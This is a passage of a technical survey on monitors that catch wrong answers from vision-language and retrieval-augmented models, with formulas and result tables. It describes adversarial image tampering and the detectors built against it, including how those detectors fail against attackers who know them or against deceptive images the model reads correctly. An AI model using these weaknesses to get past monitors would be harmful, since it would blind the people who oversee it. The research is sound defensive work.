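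In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) show which errors are hard for a probe to detect. They asked models to complete factual sentences, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. A wrong answer was close to a blind guess if the change was small, and came from a strong but misleading association if it was large, as when a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". For LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token's activations separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but separated association errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69. The probability the model gave its answer did no better than chance at detecting association errors, with an AUROC of 0.49.

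A misleading association looks much like a remembered fact in both the activations and the output, so the probe and the model's answer tend to agree, and comparing them tends to miss the error. Such errors made up about 1% of the mistakes on the least-known subjects and 29% on the best-known ones, which are presumably the subjects users ask about most.

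## When an image and its description do not match: detecting tampered images

Comparing a model's answer with its activations reveals little when both reflect the same mistaken association. When the question is about an image, a monitor can also check the answer against the image, which contains the relevant facts. Researchers have mostly used this check to detect tampering, in which someone alters an image so that a model describes something the image does not show.

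### How a tampered image misleads a model

An adversarial image contains changes that are too small for a person to notice but that lead a vision-language model, one that takes images as well as text, to a wrong reply. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, write such an image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is a change of limited size. The limit usually applies to each colour value separately:

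|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the experiments below mostly limit the change in each value to between 3 and 16. In one example from *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026), the model LLaVA captioned a tampered photograph of a dog with a frisbee as a red fire hydrant. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) cites attack success rates near 100% against two leading large commercial models of 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

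The changes shift the vectors that the vision encoder computes from the image. The language model then describes a fire hydrant because the vectors it receives resemble those of a fire hydrant, although the pixels still show a dog. The caption conflicts with the picture but agrees with the vectors, so a monitor that compared only the caption and the vectors would miss the tampering. The monitor needs a reading of the picture that the tampering has not affected.

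To get a second reading of the image, the monitor can use a different encoder, on which the tampering may have little effect, or alter the image slightly and run the same encoder again. Blurring a photograph of a dog leaves the dog recognizable but often disrupts tampering that depends on exact pixel values.

### MirrorCheck: drawing a picture from the caption

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, use different encoders. Their detector asks the model for a caption, gives the caption to an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, and compares the generated picture with the original:

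t = F(x), x′ = G(t), S = I(x) · I(x′) / (‖I(x)‖ ‖I(x′)‖).

Here F is the captioning model, G is the generator, and I is a separate image encoder that turns each picture into an embedding, a vector that summarises its content. S is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and the detector flags the image when S falls below a threshold τ. The detector can also average S over several encoders. If the caption of the dog photograph mentions only a fire hydrant, the generator produces a picture of a fire hydrant, and S should be low.

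CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders, can compare an image with a caption directly, without the drawing step. But this simpler check was right only 51% to 62% of the time on a test set that was half tampered and half clean. Fares and colleagues point to evidence that models like CLIP treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

The test set had 1,000 clean and 1,000 tampered images. The randomised version in the table picks the generator and encoders at random for each image and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. The two AttackVLM rows for a model show variants of the same attack.

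| Model | Attack | Accuracy, fixed version | Accuracy, randomised version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM-T | 96% | 95% |
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM-Q | 98% | 98% |
| BLIP | AttackVLM-T | 90% | 93% |
| BLIP | AttackVLM-Q | 89% | 97% |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM-T | 93% | 94% |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM-Q | 92% | 99% |
| BLIP-2 | Attack-Bard | 98% | 95% |
| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM-T | 79% | 90% |
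| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM-Q | 85% | 92% |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 82% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 81% | 81% |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM-T | 66% | 67% |

On two image classifiers, accuracy was between 72% and 86% across five further attacks. The result for MiniGPT-4 was weak because the scores for clean and tampered images were close. With ten encoders, the average similarity was 0.62 for clean images and 0.55 for tampered ones, compared with 0.69 and 0.49 for UniDiffuser.

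The detector has a serious false alarm problem that accuracy on a balanced test set does not reveal. Fares and colleagues set τ to maximize the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which requires tampered images and allows many false alarms. When they averaged five encoders, the detector caught 78% to 91% of tampered images and flagged roughly 9% to 22% of clean ones. With one encoder and UniDiffuser as the captioning model, clean images averaged 0.72, but the lowest scored 0.24, well below the tampered average of 0.41. This is probably because a short caption leaves out most of a busy scene, so the generator has to fill in the rest. A wrong caption for an untouched photograph can cause the same mismatch, so the alarm alone is not evidence of tampering.

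Accuracy also depends on the encoder. In one test, the ViT-B/32 encoder gave tampered images a higher average similarity than clean ones (0.81 against 0.75), and accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. The other four encoders reached 87% to 92% on the same images. Fares and colleagues warn that an encoder may be unreliable if the attacker used it to make the tampered images, because the tampering then misleads the monitor as well as the model. That probably happened here, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/32 reached 90% when a different generator, ControlNet, drew the pictures.

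MirrorCheck takes about 15 seconds per image, clean or tampered, while captioning alone takes 0.2 seconds. When the attacker knew about the detector, its accuracy ranged from 50% (no better than chance) to about 99%, depending mainly on how many encoders it used and how many of them the attacker knew.

### VALD: comparing an image with altered copies

Kadvil and colleagues avoid most of this cost by starting with a cheap test and captioning the altered copies only if the image fails it. VALD makes ten copies of the image using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, none of which should change what the picture shows. The model's own vision encoder processes the original and the copies in one batch, and VALD computes the average similarity

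A(x) = (1/K) · Σ sim( z(x), z(Tₖ(x)) ), with K = 10,

where z(x) is the embedding of the original and z(Tₖ(x)) that of the k-th copy. If A(x) is at or above a threshold, the model captions the image as usual. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean images fall below it.

An image that fails goes to a second test. The model captions the original and all ten copies, and a small text encoder turns each caption into a vector. VALD computes the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ of every pair of captions, then scales each caption's row of similarities so that it adds up to one:

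Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / Σₘ |Sᵢₘ|.

It then measures how far two rows differ by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) · log( Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k) ).

VALD treats the image as tampered if any Dᵢⱼ exceeds a second threshold, so one odd caption is enough to trigger the alarm. Suppose there are only three captions. Two describe a dog and have a similarity of 0.9, and the third describes a fire hydrant and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. The divergence from one dog caption to the other is about 0.005, while the divergence from a dog caption to the fire hydrant caption is about 1.5.

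After an alarm, a larger language model merges the captions into one, keeping what most of them share. For a tampered photograph of a snowy bench, the original caption described a coconut beauty product, but the copies' captions mostly described a bench in a snow-covered park. The merged caption kept the bench and the snow but dropped the beauty product and a bird that few captions mentioned.

The main tests used 1,000 images and three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The caption score is the similarity between the model's caption and one written by a person.

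| Model | Images | Flagged as tampered | Caption score, no defence | Caption score, VALD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Clean | 4.0% | 0.722 | 0.723 |
| | MF-ii | 99.8% | 0.268 | 0.716 |
| | MixAttack | 99.1% | 0.440 | 0.701 |
| | M-Attack | 99.5% | 0.360 | 0.673 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Clean | 4.6% | 0.703 | 0.705 |
| | MF-ii | 99.9% | 0.217 | 0.706 |
| | MixAttack | 99.8% | 0.305 | 0.709 |
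| | M-Attack | 99.7% | 0.261 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-VL | Clean | 7.0% | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| | MF-ii | 98.7% | 0.534 | 0.711 |
| | MixAttack | 91.2% | 0.565 | 0.704 |
| | M-Attack | 95.5% | 0.484 | 0.689 |

The detection rate for MixAttack on Qwen3-VL was 91.2%, but most of the missed images had probably done little harm, since merging captions for every image, flagged or not, raised the score only from 0.704 to 0.705. The 7.0% false alarm rate is a clearer weakness because it exceeds the 5% target even after the second test.

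A clean image that passes the first test takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without any defence. An image that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds, 18 of them spent on captions. The second test clears only about 1% more of the clean images, but the merging step needs the captions anyway. If 95% of images are clean, the average time is 3.8 seconds and only about 57% of alarms are real. False alarms mainly add time, because merging does not make the captions of clean images worse. When Kadvil and colleagues merged captions for every clean image, LLaVA's caption score rose slightly, to 0.733.

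VALD combines several kinds of alteration because some tampered images withstand one of them. Under M-Attack, the caption score was 0.707 with blur alone but 0.359 with crops alone, which was no better than with no defence. Kadvil and colleagues expect the combination to make VALD harder to evade, but they did not test it against images designed to evade the whole detector.

More copies do not always help either. Under M-Attack, the score rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. Merging works by majority, so it fails if most copies produce the same error. For a noisy photograph of two motorcycles, most of the copies' captions mentioned three, and so did the merged caption. Xu and colleagues apply the same principle to text. They reword a question and split it into simpler ones, then combine the answers.

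### Response profiles

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) replace the single similarity score with a profile of 43 numbers. They study CLIP-style classifiers, which choose the class name whose vector is closest to the image's. Their detector computes the image's similarity to each of 70 general prompts in seven categories (animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants), giving a list of similarities s(x).

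Some of the 43 numbers summarise the similarities in each category or measure whether related prompts get similar values. Others measure how far the list is from those of clean training images, as an ordinary anomaly detector would. The closest equivalent of VALD's first test is the average change in the list under a set A of three mild alterations, such as a small shift, a blur or a change in contrast:

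Δ(x) = (1/|A|) · Σ ‖ s(x) − s(a(x)) ‖, summed over the alterations a in A.

A small neural network, trained on clean and tampered images, turns the profile into a score.

Across three image collections, three models and five attacks, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.9995 when the network was tested on the same attack it had trained on. When it was trained on one attack and tested on the other four, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.998. In one setting with a 5% false alarm rate, the category summaries alone detected 74% of tampered images. Adding the two measures of stability under alteration raised this to 88%, more than any other single addition, and the full profile detected 93%.

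The classifier's confidence in its top class, a much simpler signal, had a higher AUROC than the profile in 6 of the 15 settings on Tiny-ImageNet, one of the three collections. But on STL-10, another of the collections, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.91, while the profile's never fell below 0.95. The full profile takes about 30 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the confidence check. Against attackers who took the detector into account, the profile's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.86. These results come from classifiers, so they don't establish how well the method would protect a model that writes captions.

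### Performance at a stricter threshold

A false alarm rate of 5% is too high for many services. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) compared detectors at a target rate of 0.1%, using 100,000 clean images and a CLIP classifier. Four of the detectors look for changes between an image and altered copies of it, and their results varied widely. Against PGD-40, a standard attack, Feature Squeezing, which simplifies the image's colours and smooths it, detected 21% of successful attacks. TTP, which adds padding around the image, detected 96%, but only 59% against a different attack.

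At such a strict target, a few high-scoring clean images can push the threshold above the scores of many attacks. Wan and Yang's own detector addresses this with a second classifier that must confirm each alarm. In repeated trials, this check removed 62% of the false alarms and raised the average number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

Their detector caught 99.97% of the PGD-40 attacks, with 27 false alarms among the 100,000 clean images. It reads the encoder's internal features rather than using altered copies, and it must be trained on tampered images. For an operator who has such images, a trained detector may therefore be better than a test for disagreement, at least against attackers who don't know about it.

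### Clean images unlike the calibration set

Tests based on altered copies did have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of image. Wan and Yang set thresholds to give a 0.5% false alarm rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, then applied them to pictures of food, textures and land taken from satellites. None of the four detectors that use altered copies flagged more than 0.65% of the clean images in any group, while GeoLID, which scores the geometry of an image's features, flagged 57% of the clean satellite images.

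*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* shows how such failures arise. Its detector, SAEgis, checks 256 internal features associated with tampering and counts how many of them an image activates.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* tested a detector on medical images after setting its threshold for 2% false alarms on everyday photographs. A version that reads a single layer flagged about 41 of 100 unaltered medical images, because medical images activate more of the features it monitors than everyday photographs do. Combining three layers reduced the number to about 13.

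VALD has this problem too. It flagged more clean images when its thresholds had been set on a different collection of everyday photographs, so Kadvil and colleagues recommend setting them again for each new kind of image.

### Misleading images that raise no alarm

All these detectors look for signs that the model has misread an image, so they cannot detect a deceptive image that the model reads correctly. Suppose someone edits a scanned invoice so that the total reads 9,000 instead of 900. The model correctly reports a total of 9,000, and it gives the same answer for cropped or compressed copies. A picture generated from the caption also shows an invoice, so MirrorCheck has no mismatch to detect. The same applies to a staged photograph or a genuine one from a different event. A monitor needs evidence from outside the image to expose the deception, such as the original file or the supplier's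 records.

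## When the image contradicts what the model expects to see

A model can also misreport an image that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, and a user asks a vision-language model what kind of bird it is. The model may answer "parrot" because pirates in its training data usually have parrots. Researchers call this prior override, because the model's prior, the answer it would give from expectation alone, has overridden the image. The user can't detect the error from the text alone, because "parrot" reads as fluently as "eagle".

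Such errors look like a good target for a disagreement monitor because the encoder's vectors may still represent an eagle while the text reads "parrot". With a tampered image, the vectors already represent the wrong thing. Whether a monitor can use the conflict between vectors and text depends on how the model resolves it and how much information about the eagle remains in the activations.

### How often the prior wins

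*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tests eleven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 2,320 conflicts between image and prior, including the pirate. Each conflict pairs an image with a question or an unfinished statement. Most of the results come from WHOOPS, a collection of 500 images that defy common sense. A conflict counts for a model only if the model gives the prior's answer when it receives no image, which leaves about 400 WHOOPS conflicts per model.

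The main measurement is the logit margin, which in this example is the logit of "eagle" minus that of "parrot", taken at the first token of each answer. The margin is positive when the model favours the image and negative when it favours its prior. Measuring the margin without the image and reversing its sign gives the strength of the prior.

The models' answers followed the image in 64% to 82% of the WHOOPS conflicts, depending on the model, and the prior in the rest. Larger commercial models follow the image more often. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon followed the prior in only two to four of the 41 to 58 conflicts checked per model, although blur and noise made all three rely less on the image.

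### Clarity and prior strength

Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the images or added noise to them, then fitted the chance P that the image wins:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = a · log τ − b · π + c.

Here π is the strength of the prior relative to its average, and τ measures the clarity of the image. For a blur of width σ, τ = 1/(1 + σ²), so a sharp image has τ = 1. The weights a and b measure how much clarity and the prior matter, respectively.

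For LLaVA-1.5, the blur weight a is 0.31 and the prior weight b is 0.22. Suppose the image wins 73% of the time when it is sharp and the prior has average strength. A blur of width 4 lowers the log-odds by 0.31 × log 17 = 0.88, which reduces the image's chance of winning to 53%. A prior that is four logits stronger has the same effect. Both weights were clearly positive on ten of the eleven models, and on Gemma 3 only the blur weight was. On most models the two effects had no detectable interaction, so blur reduces support for the image whether the prior is weak or strong.

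The formula describes a tendency but predicts single cases poorly. It explains 3% to 10% of the variation on new conflicts, and its AUROC for predicting which side wins is between 0.60 and 0.71. A monitor could use it to flag risky requests but not to decide whether a particular answer is wrong.

Blur also matters only if it remains after the model's preprocessing. Three of the models shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels across, which removes most of the blur in a large photograph. These models' clarity weights were close to zero when Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size image, but between 0.31 and 0.33 when they blurred the shrunken one. A monitor that checks image quality should therefore check the version the model receives.

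### When overriding the image is right

A conflict between the image and the answer can be a sign of good judgement. Suppose 95% of the birds on pirates' shoulders are parrots and the rest are eagles. A badly blurred picture shows a shape that an eagle would produce three times as often as a parrot. From the picture alone, the chance of an eagle is 75%. By Bayes' rule, the chance given both the picture and the prior is

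(0.05 × 3) / (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1) = 14%.

"Parrot" is the better answer, although the visual evidence, read perfectly, favours "eagle". If one channel gives the eagle 0.75 and the other gives it 0.14, the disagreement score is 0.61 even though the model has made no error. If a sharp picture favoured an eagle by 1,000 to 1, the chance of an eagle would rise to 98%, and "parrot" would be an error.

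Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If 99.9% of the birds are parrots and a blurred picture favours an eagle by 30 to 1, the probability of an eagle is 97% from the picture alone and 3% once the prior is included. The score is 0.94, but the model should still answer "parrot". To recognise a fault, the monitor needs information about how reliable the picture is and how strong the prior should be. A threshold calibrated on sharp photographs could produce many false alarms when the camera is in fog.

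The fitted formula adds the evidence and the prior in log-odds, as Bayes' rule does, but Vankadaru and DuTell did not test whether the models weigh the two correctly. Their results also don't show how often an override is justified in ordinary use, because the image is right in every one of their conflicts. In ordinary use the prior can be right too, since most photographs of pirates with birds do show parrots.

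An answer that stays the same under blur is equally hard to interpret. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects disappeared. Between 29% and 48% of the answers from three models never changed. On RePOPE, a test of whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct.

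That last figure is less striking than it seems. Neither the answer nor the correct label changes in this group, so 93.3% is also the group's accuracy on sharp images. A model that read the sharp image correctly, answered "no", and fell back on "no" once it could no longer make out the object would give the same answers as a model that ignored the image throughout. Zhou and colleagues note that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence survives the blur.

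### From the eagle to the answer

The image's influence comes mostly from the object that contradicts the prior. LLaVA-NeXT answered "eagle" until Vankadaru and DuTell turned the eagle grey. In ten of the eleven models, degrading the object lowered the margin more than degrading everything else in the picture. Greying a patch of the same size elsewhere had little effect.

To locate this evidence, the researchers ran each model on the original image and replaced some of its activations with those from a grey copy. If the margin fell as it did when the model was given the grey copy itself, the replaced activations had carried the evidence. In the early layers, the replacement lowered the margin only at the tokens that represent the image. In the late layers, it did so mainly at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The effect at the last token overtook the effect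 at the image tokens between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

The crossing came at about the same depth when the image agreed with the prior. The model uses its ordinary route for reading images in both cases, so a monitor can't look for a special override mechanism.

A small set of attention heads carries much of the visual evidence into the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell chose 20 heads per model and replaced each head's output with its average. In seven of the eight architectures, this reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image over the model's prior. Tripling each head's deviation from its average output recovered only 12% to 33% of the 31 to 72 images per model that the prior had overridden. On ViLP, a second set of conflicts, the same tripling reversed 3% to 12% of the answers that had followed the image, so it is not a general fix.

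Changing the image helped even less. Sharpening the object or raising its contrast never reliably increased how often the model's answer matched the image instead of its expectation. Restoring the object in a heavily blurred image did, by 10 to 35 points, because the blur had removed detail.

This is a problem for monitors that compare an image with altered copies, as VALD does to detect tampering, because blurring the pirate makes "parrot" more likely. Cropping the image to the object reversed 13% to 29% of the answers that followed the prior, but also 7% to 19% of those that followed the image. Suppose a model gives 300 right answers and 100 wrong ones in which the prior overrode the image, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the crop changes the answer. At those rates, it would catch 13 to 29 errors and wrongly flag 21 to 57 right answers.

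### Reading the choice before the answer

The evidence reaches the answer position before the last layer, so a monitor can try to read the outcome early. Vankadaru and DuTell do this without training a probe. They take the activation vector h at the answer position in a middle layer and compute

r = h · (u_eagle − u_parrot),

where the vectors u are those the model uses at its last layer to turn activations into logits. The result, which they call the readout, is roughly the margin the model would have if it stopped at that layer.

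The readout predicts which answer the model will give. Its AUROC compares conflicts the image wins with conflicts the prior wins, and it varies widely between models:

| Model | Depth of the crossing | AUROC at 62.5% of depth | AUROC at 75% of depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Idefics2-8B | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
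| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| BakLLaVA-7B | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Emu3-Chat | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fuyu-8B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The depth of the crossing explains most of the variation. In InstructBLIP, the image's evidence has largely reached the answer position by three quarters of the model's depth, so the readout is close to the final decision. In Qwen2.5-VL, the evidence is only just arriving at that point. However, Fuyu crosses at almost the same depth as Qwen2.5-VL and has a much better readout, so depth is not the whole explanation.

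An AUROC of 0.93 on these conflicts doesn't show that the readout detects errors in general. The prior is always wrong here, so predicting that it will win is the same as predicting an error. On ordinary questions the prior can be right, so the two predictions differ. For the three LLaVA models, the difference between "yes" and "no" at the middle layer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.74 on POPE, a test of whether objects are present, and 0.45 to 0.48 on HallusionBench, a test with visual illusions. The same difference at the last layer reached 0.75 to 0.84 on POPE and on another general benchmark, but at most 0.57 on HallusionBench. An operator who can wait for the last layer therefore gets a better signal.

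The readout also requires both candidate answers. A monitor could obtain "parrot" by asking the question without the image, but it has no indication that it should check for "eagle". Yes/no questions avoid this difficulty but bring back the offset that Villuri and colleagues found in logic problems. LLaVA-NeXT's readout had an AUROC of 0.55 on a set of natural photographs. This rose to 0.88 after Vankadaru and DuTell subtracted the readout's median to remove the model's default answer.

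### Is the eagle still in the activations?

Several studies find the right visual information inside models that give the wrong answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models, the deeper layers paid more attention to the marked region than to the rest of the picture, even when the model answered incorrectly. In one case, a model attended to the right place but answered "nano receiver", apparently because the phrase often appears with the brand name Logitech.

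*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examines the vectors that attention heads copy from the image tokens. On a third of the artistic style questions in the BLINK benchmark, these vectors contained the right information but the model's output did not reflect it.

Zhou and colleagues used pairs of pictures that differ in one countable detail, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but in 6 of the edited ones. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict the count, from 1 to 9, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar count instead of the true one, a probe with an accuracy above 90% assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some middle layer. The share was 62.5% for the 7B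 model. The familiar count became dominant in later layers.

Attention to the third leg is weak evidence that the model saw it and ignored it. A head can attend to the bird on the pirate's shoulder and pass on only that it has feathers and a curved beak, which would also fit a parrot. The same attention pattern appears with both right and wrong answers, so it is also a poor signal of error. The AUROC scores in *Seeing but Not Believing* measure how well attention picks out the marked region, not how well it detects errors.

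Decoding is stronger evidence, though a probe can read information that the rest of the network never uses. To test whether the model uses the leg count, Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the normal ostrich picture and replaced the last token's activations, one layer at a time, with those from the edited picture. If the model relied on the count at a given layer, the swap there should have moved its output toward three legs. The swap had little effect through the middle layers. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift in the margin jumped from 0.07 to 0.22 logits, almost entirely because of that layer's attention step. At the last layer, where the swap replaces the whole output, the shift was 0.30 logits, so the third leg's total effect on the output was small.

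This shows that the count a probe finds in the middle layers does not yet drive the answer, but the model may not have discarded it. The swap left the image tokens untouched, and the work on the pirate found that evidence normally stays in those tokens until late in the network, even when the image and the prior agree. A late effect is therefore normal when the model uses the image correctly. In the other half of the 3B model's failures, no sufficiently accurate probe favoured the true count, so the model may have misperceived the picture.

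Amplifying the heads gives better evidence that the model has usable information. In 12% to 33% of overridden cases, strengthening signals already inside the model was enough to produce the answer the image supports. In the remaining cases, the visual evidence may have been absent, too weak, or elsewhere in the model.

A monitor needs a probe that is right often enough when it contradicts the model's answer, even if that doesn't settle what the model saw. The probes for counting legs had a narrow task and a known list of possible answers, but few operators know in advance which detail of a picture will matter. The available detectors therefore estimate directly whether the answer will be wrong, without determining what the image shows.

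### Predicting the error before the first word

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's errors before it writes anything. They collected 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks and ran eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on them. GPT-4 judged whether each answer invented something or contradicted the correct answer, and its judgments matched the consensus of human experts on 97% of a sample of 200.

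Probes trained on activations from the vision encoder's output had an average AUROC of 0.69, as did probes on the last image token in the language model's final layer. Probes on the last token of the question averaged 0.87. They scored between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the eight models and 0.61 for the eighth, FastVLM.

The encoder's output does not depend on the question, so a probe that reads it gives every question about the same picture the same score. It can recognise difficult pictures but not a conflict between the picture and a particular answer. The probe on the last question token can combine the picture with the question. However, it learns to respond to any sign of a likely error, so a high score may mean that the model's prior overrode the image, that the calculation was hard or that the text was unreadable.

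Some of the high AUROC may come from probes recognising the difficult kinds of question, which alone can raise their overall score. The average AUROC was 0.88 for questions about objects, 0.80 for attributes such as colour, and 0.71 for relationships between objects. On questions about video and the order of events, the models were wrong 47% of the time and the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

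Gemma 3 was wrong on about 11% of the questions. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and detection, its probe caught 71% of the errors, and 57% of its alarms were correct. Out of 1,000 questions, the probe would catch about 78 errors, miss 32 and raise 58 false alarms. For most of the other models, about half of the alarms were false. Kogilathota and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure performance, so the probes would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

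They compared internal readings only with one another. Two thirds of their questions had yes/no answers, for which the logit margin would have been an obvious baseline that needs almost no extra computation. Without that comparison, the results don't establish how much the probe adds to what the output shows.

Results from a later detector suggest that the mixture of benchmarks in *HALP* made the task easier. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) combined several probes that read the activations while the model writes its answer, and tested them on one benchmark at a time. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best combination had an AUROC of 0.87 on CRAG-MM and 0.76 on MMMU-Pro, compared with 0.92 for the last question token in *HALP*. The questions and the definition of an error also differ, which could also explain some of the gap.

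### Conflict among the last layer's features

Evidential conflict comes closer to a true disagreement score and needs no training. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict*, treat each number in the last layer's activation vector as a piece of evidence. Depending on its sign and the model's weights, it speaks for or against each token in the vocabulary. They add up the evidence for each token and the evidence against it, and turn both into degrees of belief between 0 and 1 using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. The conflict is

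κ = Σᵢ m⁺(i) · m⁻(not i),

where m⁺(i) is the belief that the favourable evidence gives to token i, and m⁻(not i) is the belief that the unfavourable evidence gives to the other tokens. If the evidence for "parrot" gives it a belief of 0.8 and the evidence against it gives 0.6 to the alternatives, "parrot" adds 0.48 to κ. The score for a whole answer is the highest κ of any of its tokens.

Huang and colleagues tested the score on PRE-HAL, their own set of multiple-choice questions about perception and reasoning, using three older models that got 14% to 24% of the questions wrong. They compared it with several scores based on the models' output. Semantic entropy and self-consistency require the model to answer each question several times because they measure how much its answers vary. The last row of the table is calculated from the row above it.

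| AUROC | LLaVA-v1.5 | mPLUG-Owl2 | mPLUG-Owl3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential conflict | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Length of the answer | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Self-consistency | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Sum of log-probabilities, reversed | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

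Huang and colleagues report that evidential conflict outperformed the other scores computed from a single answer, but self-consistency outperformed it on two of the three models. At a false alarm rate of 8%, evidential conflict detected only 16% to 21% of the errors.

The comparison is also unfair to the simplest baseline, the sum of log-probabilities. This sum is high when the model is confident, so a monitor should treat low values as the warning sign. Reversing the score raises an AUROC of 0.24 to 0.76. The reversed score clearly beats evidential conflict on two models and comes within 0.01 of it on the third.

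Evidential conflict has another weakness as a detector of prior override. The model has already combined the image with the prior by the last layer, so a high κ doesn't show which of them supports which answer. If the late layers strongly favor "parrot", there may also be little conflict left to measure. Training that rewards agreement with the image could change how much evidence for the eagle reaches the last layer.

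## When an answer departs from the retrieved documents

A model's stored knowledge can override a document much as it can override a picture. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system searches a collection for passages relevant to a user's question, adds them to the prompt, and has the model answer from them. Suppose a civil servant asks a chatbot about the daily travel allowance. The system retrieves the current rules, which set it at 60 euros, but the model's training data contained an older version that set it at 50. If the model answers "50 euros", it has departed from the document.

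When a model answers from retrieved documents, researchers use "hallucination" for any claim that the documents contradict or don't support, even if the claim is true. A monitor could detect such claims by measuring how much the model draws on the documents and how much on its stored knowledge, without a second model to check the answer.

### Copying from the document and recalling from memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor built around two routes through the network. Attention heads carry information from the document to the position where the model generates its answer. Some of them, called copying heads, raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. Feed-forward blocks supply much of the model's stored knowledge. This division is approximate, because feed-forward blocks also process what the attention heads have brought in from the document.

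Sun and colleagues studied the routes in Llama-2-7B using RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and short reports that models wrote from documents and human annotators marked for hallucinations. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, faithful responses were more similar than hallucinated ones to the passages the head attended to. The later feed-forward blocks changed the model's predictions more in hallucinated responses than in faithful ones.

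In another experiment, researchers scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five later feed-forward blocks by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of faithful responses more than the same changes to neighbouring components did. So these components matter for faithful answers, but the experiment doesn't show that their ordinary variation causes hallucinations.

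In 77.5% of the hallucinations examined, GPT-4o judged that the passage the heads attended to most contained the information that exposed the error. The model lost that information later, so attention to the right place is as poor a sign of a correct answer here as it is with images.

### The ReDeEP score

ReDeEP computes two scores for each token of the answer. For the external context score, it takes the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention from a given attention head and averages their final-layer vectors into a vector e. The score E is the cosine similarity between e and the answer token's own final-layer vector. A high E means the answer token resembles the part of the document the head attended to.

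The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction. ReDeEP converts the activations just before and just after the block into probabilities over the vocabulary, p and q, as if the model had stopped at that point. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

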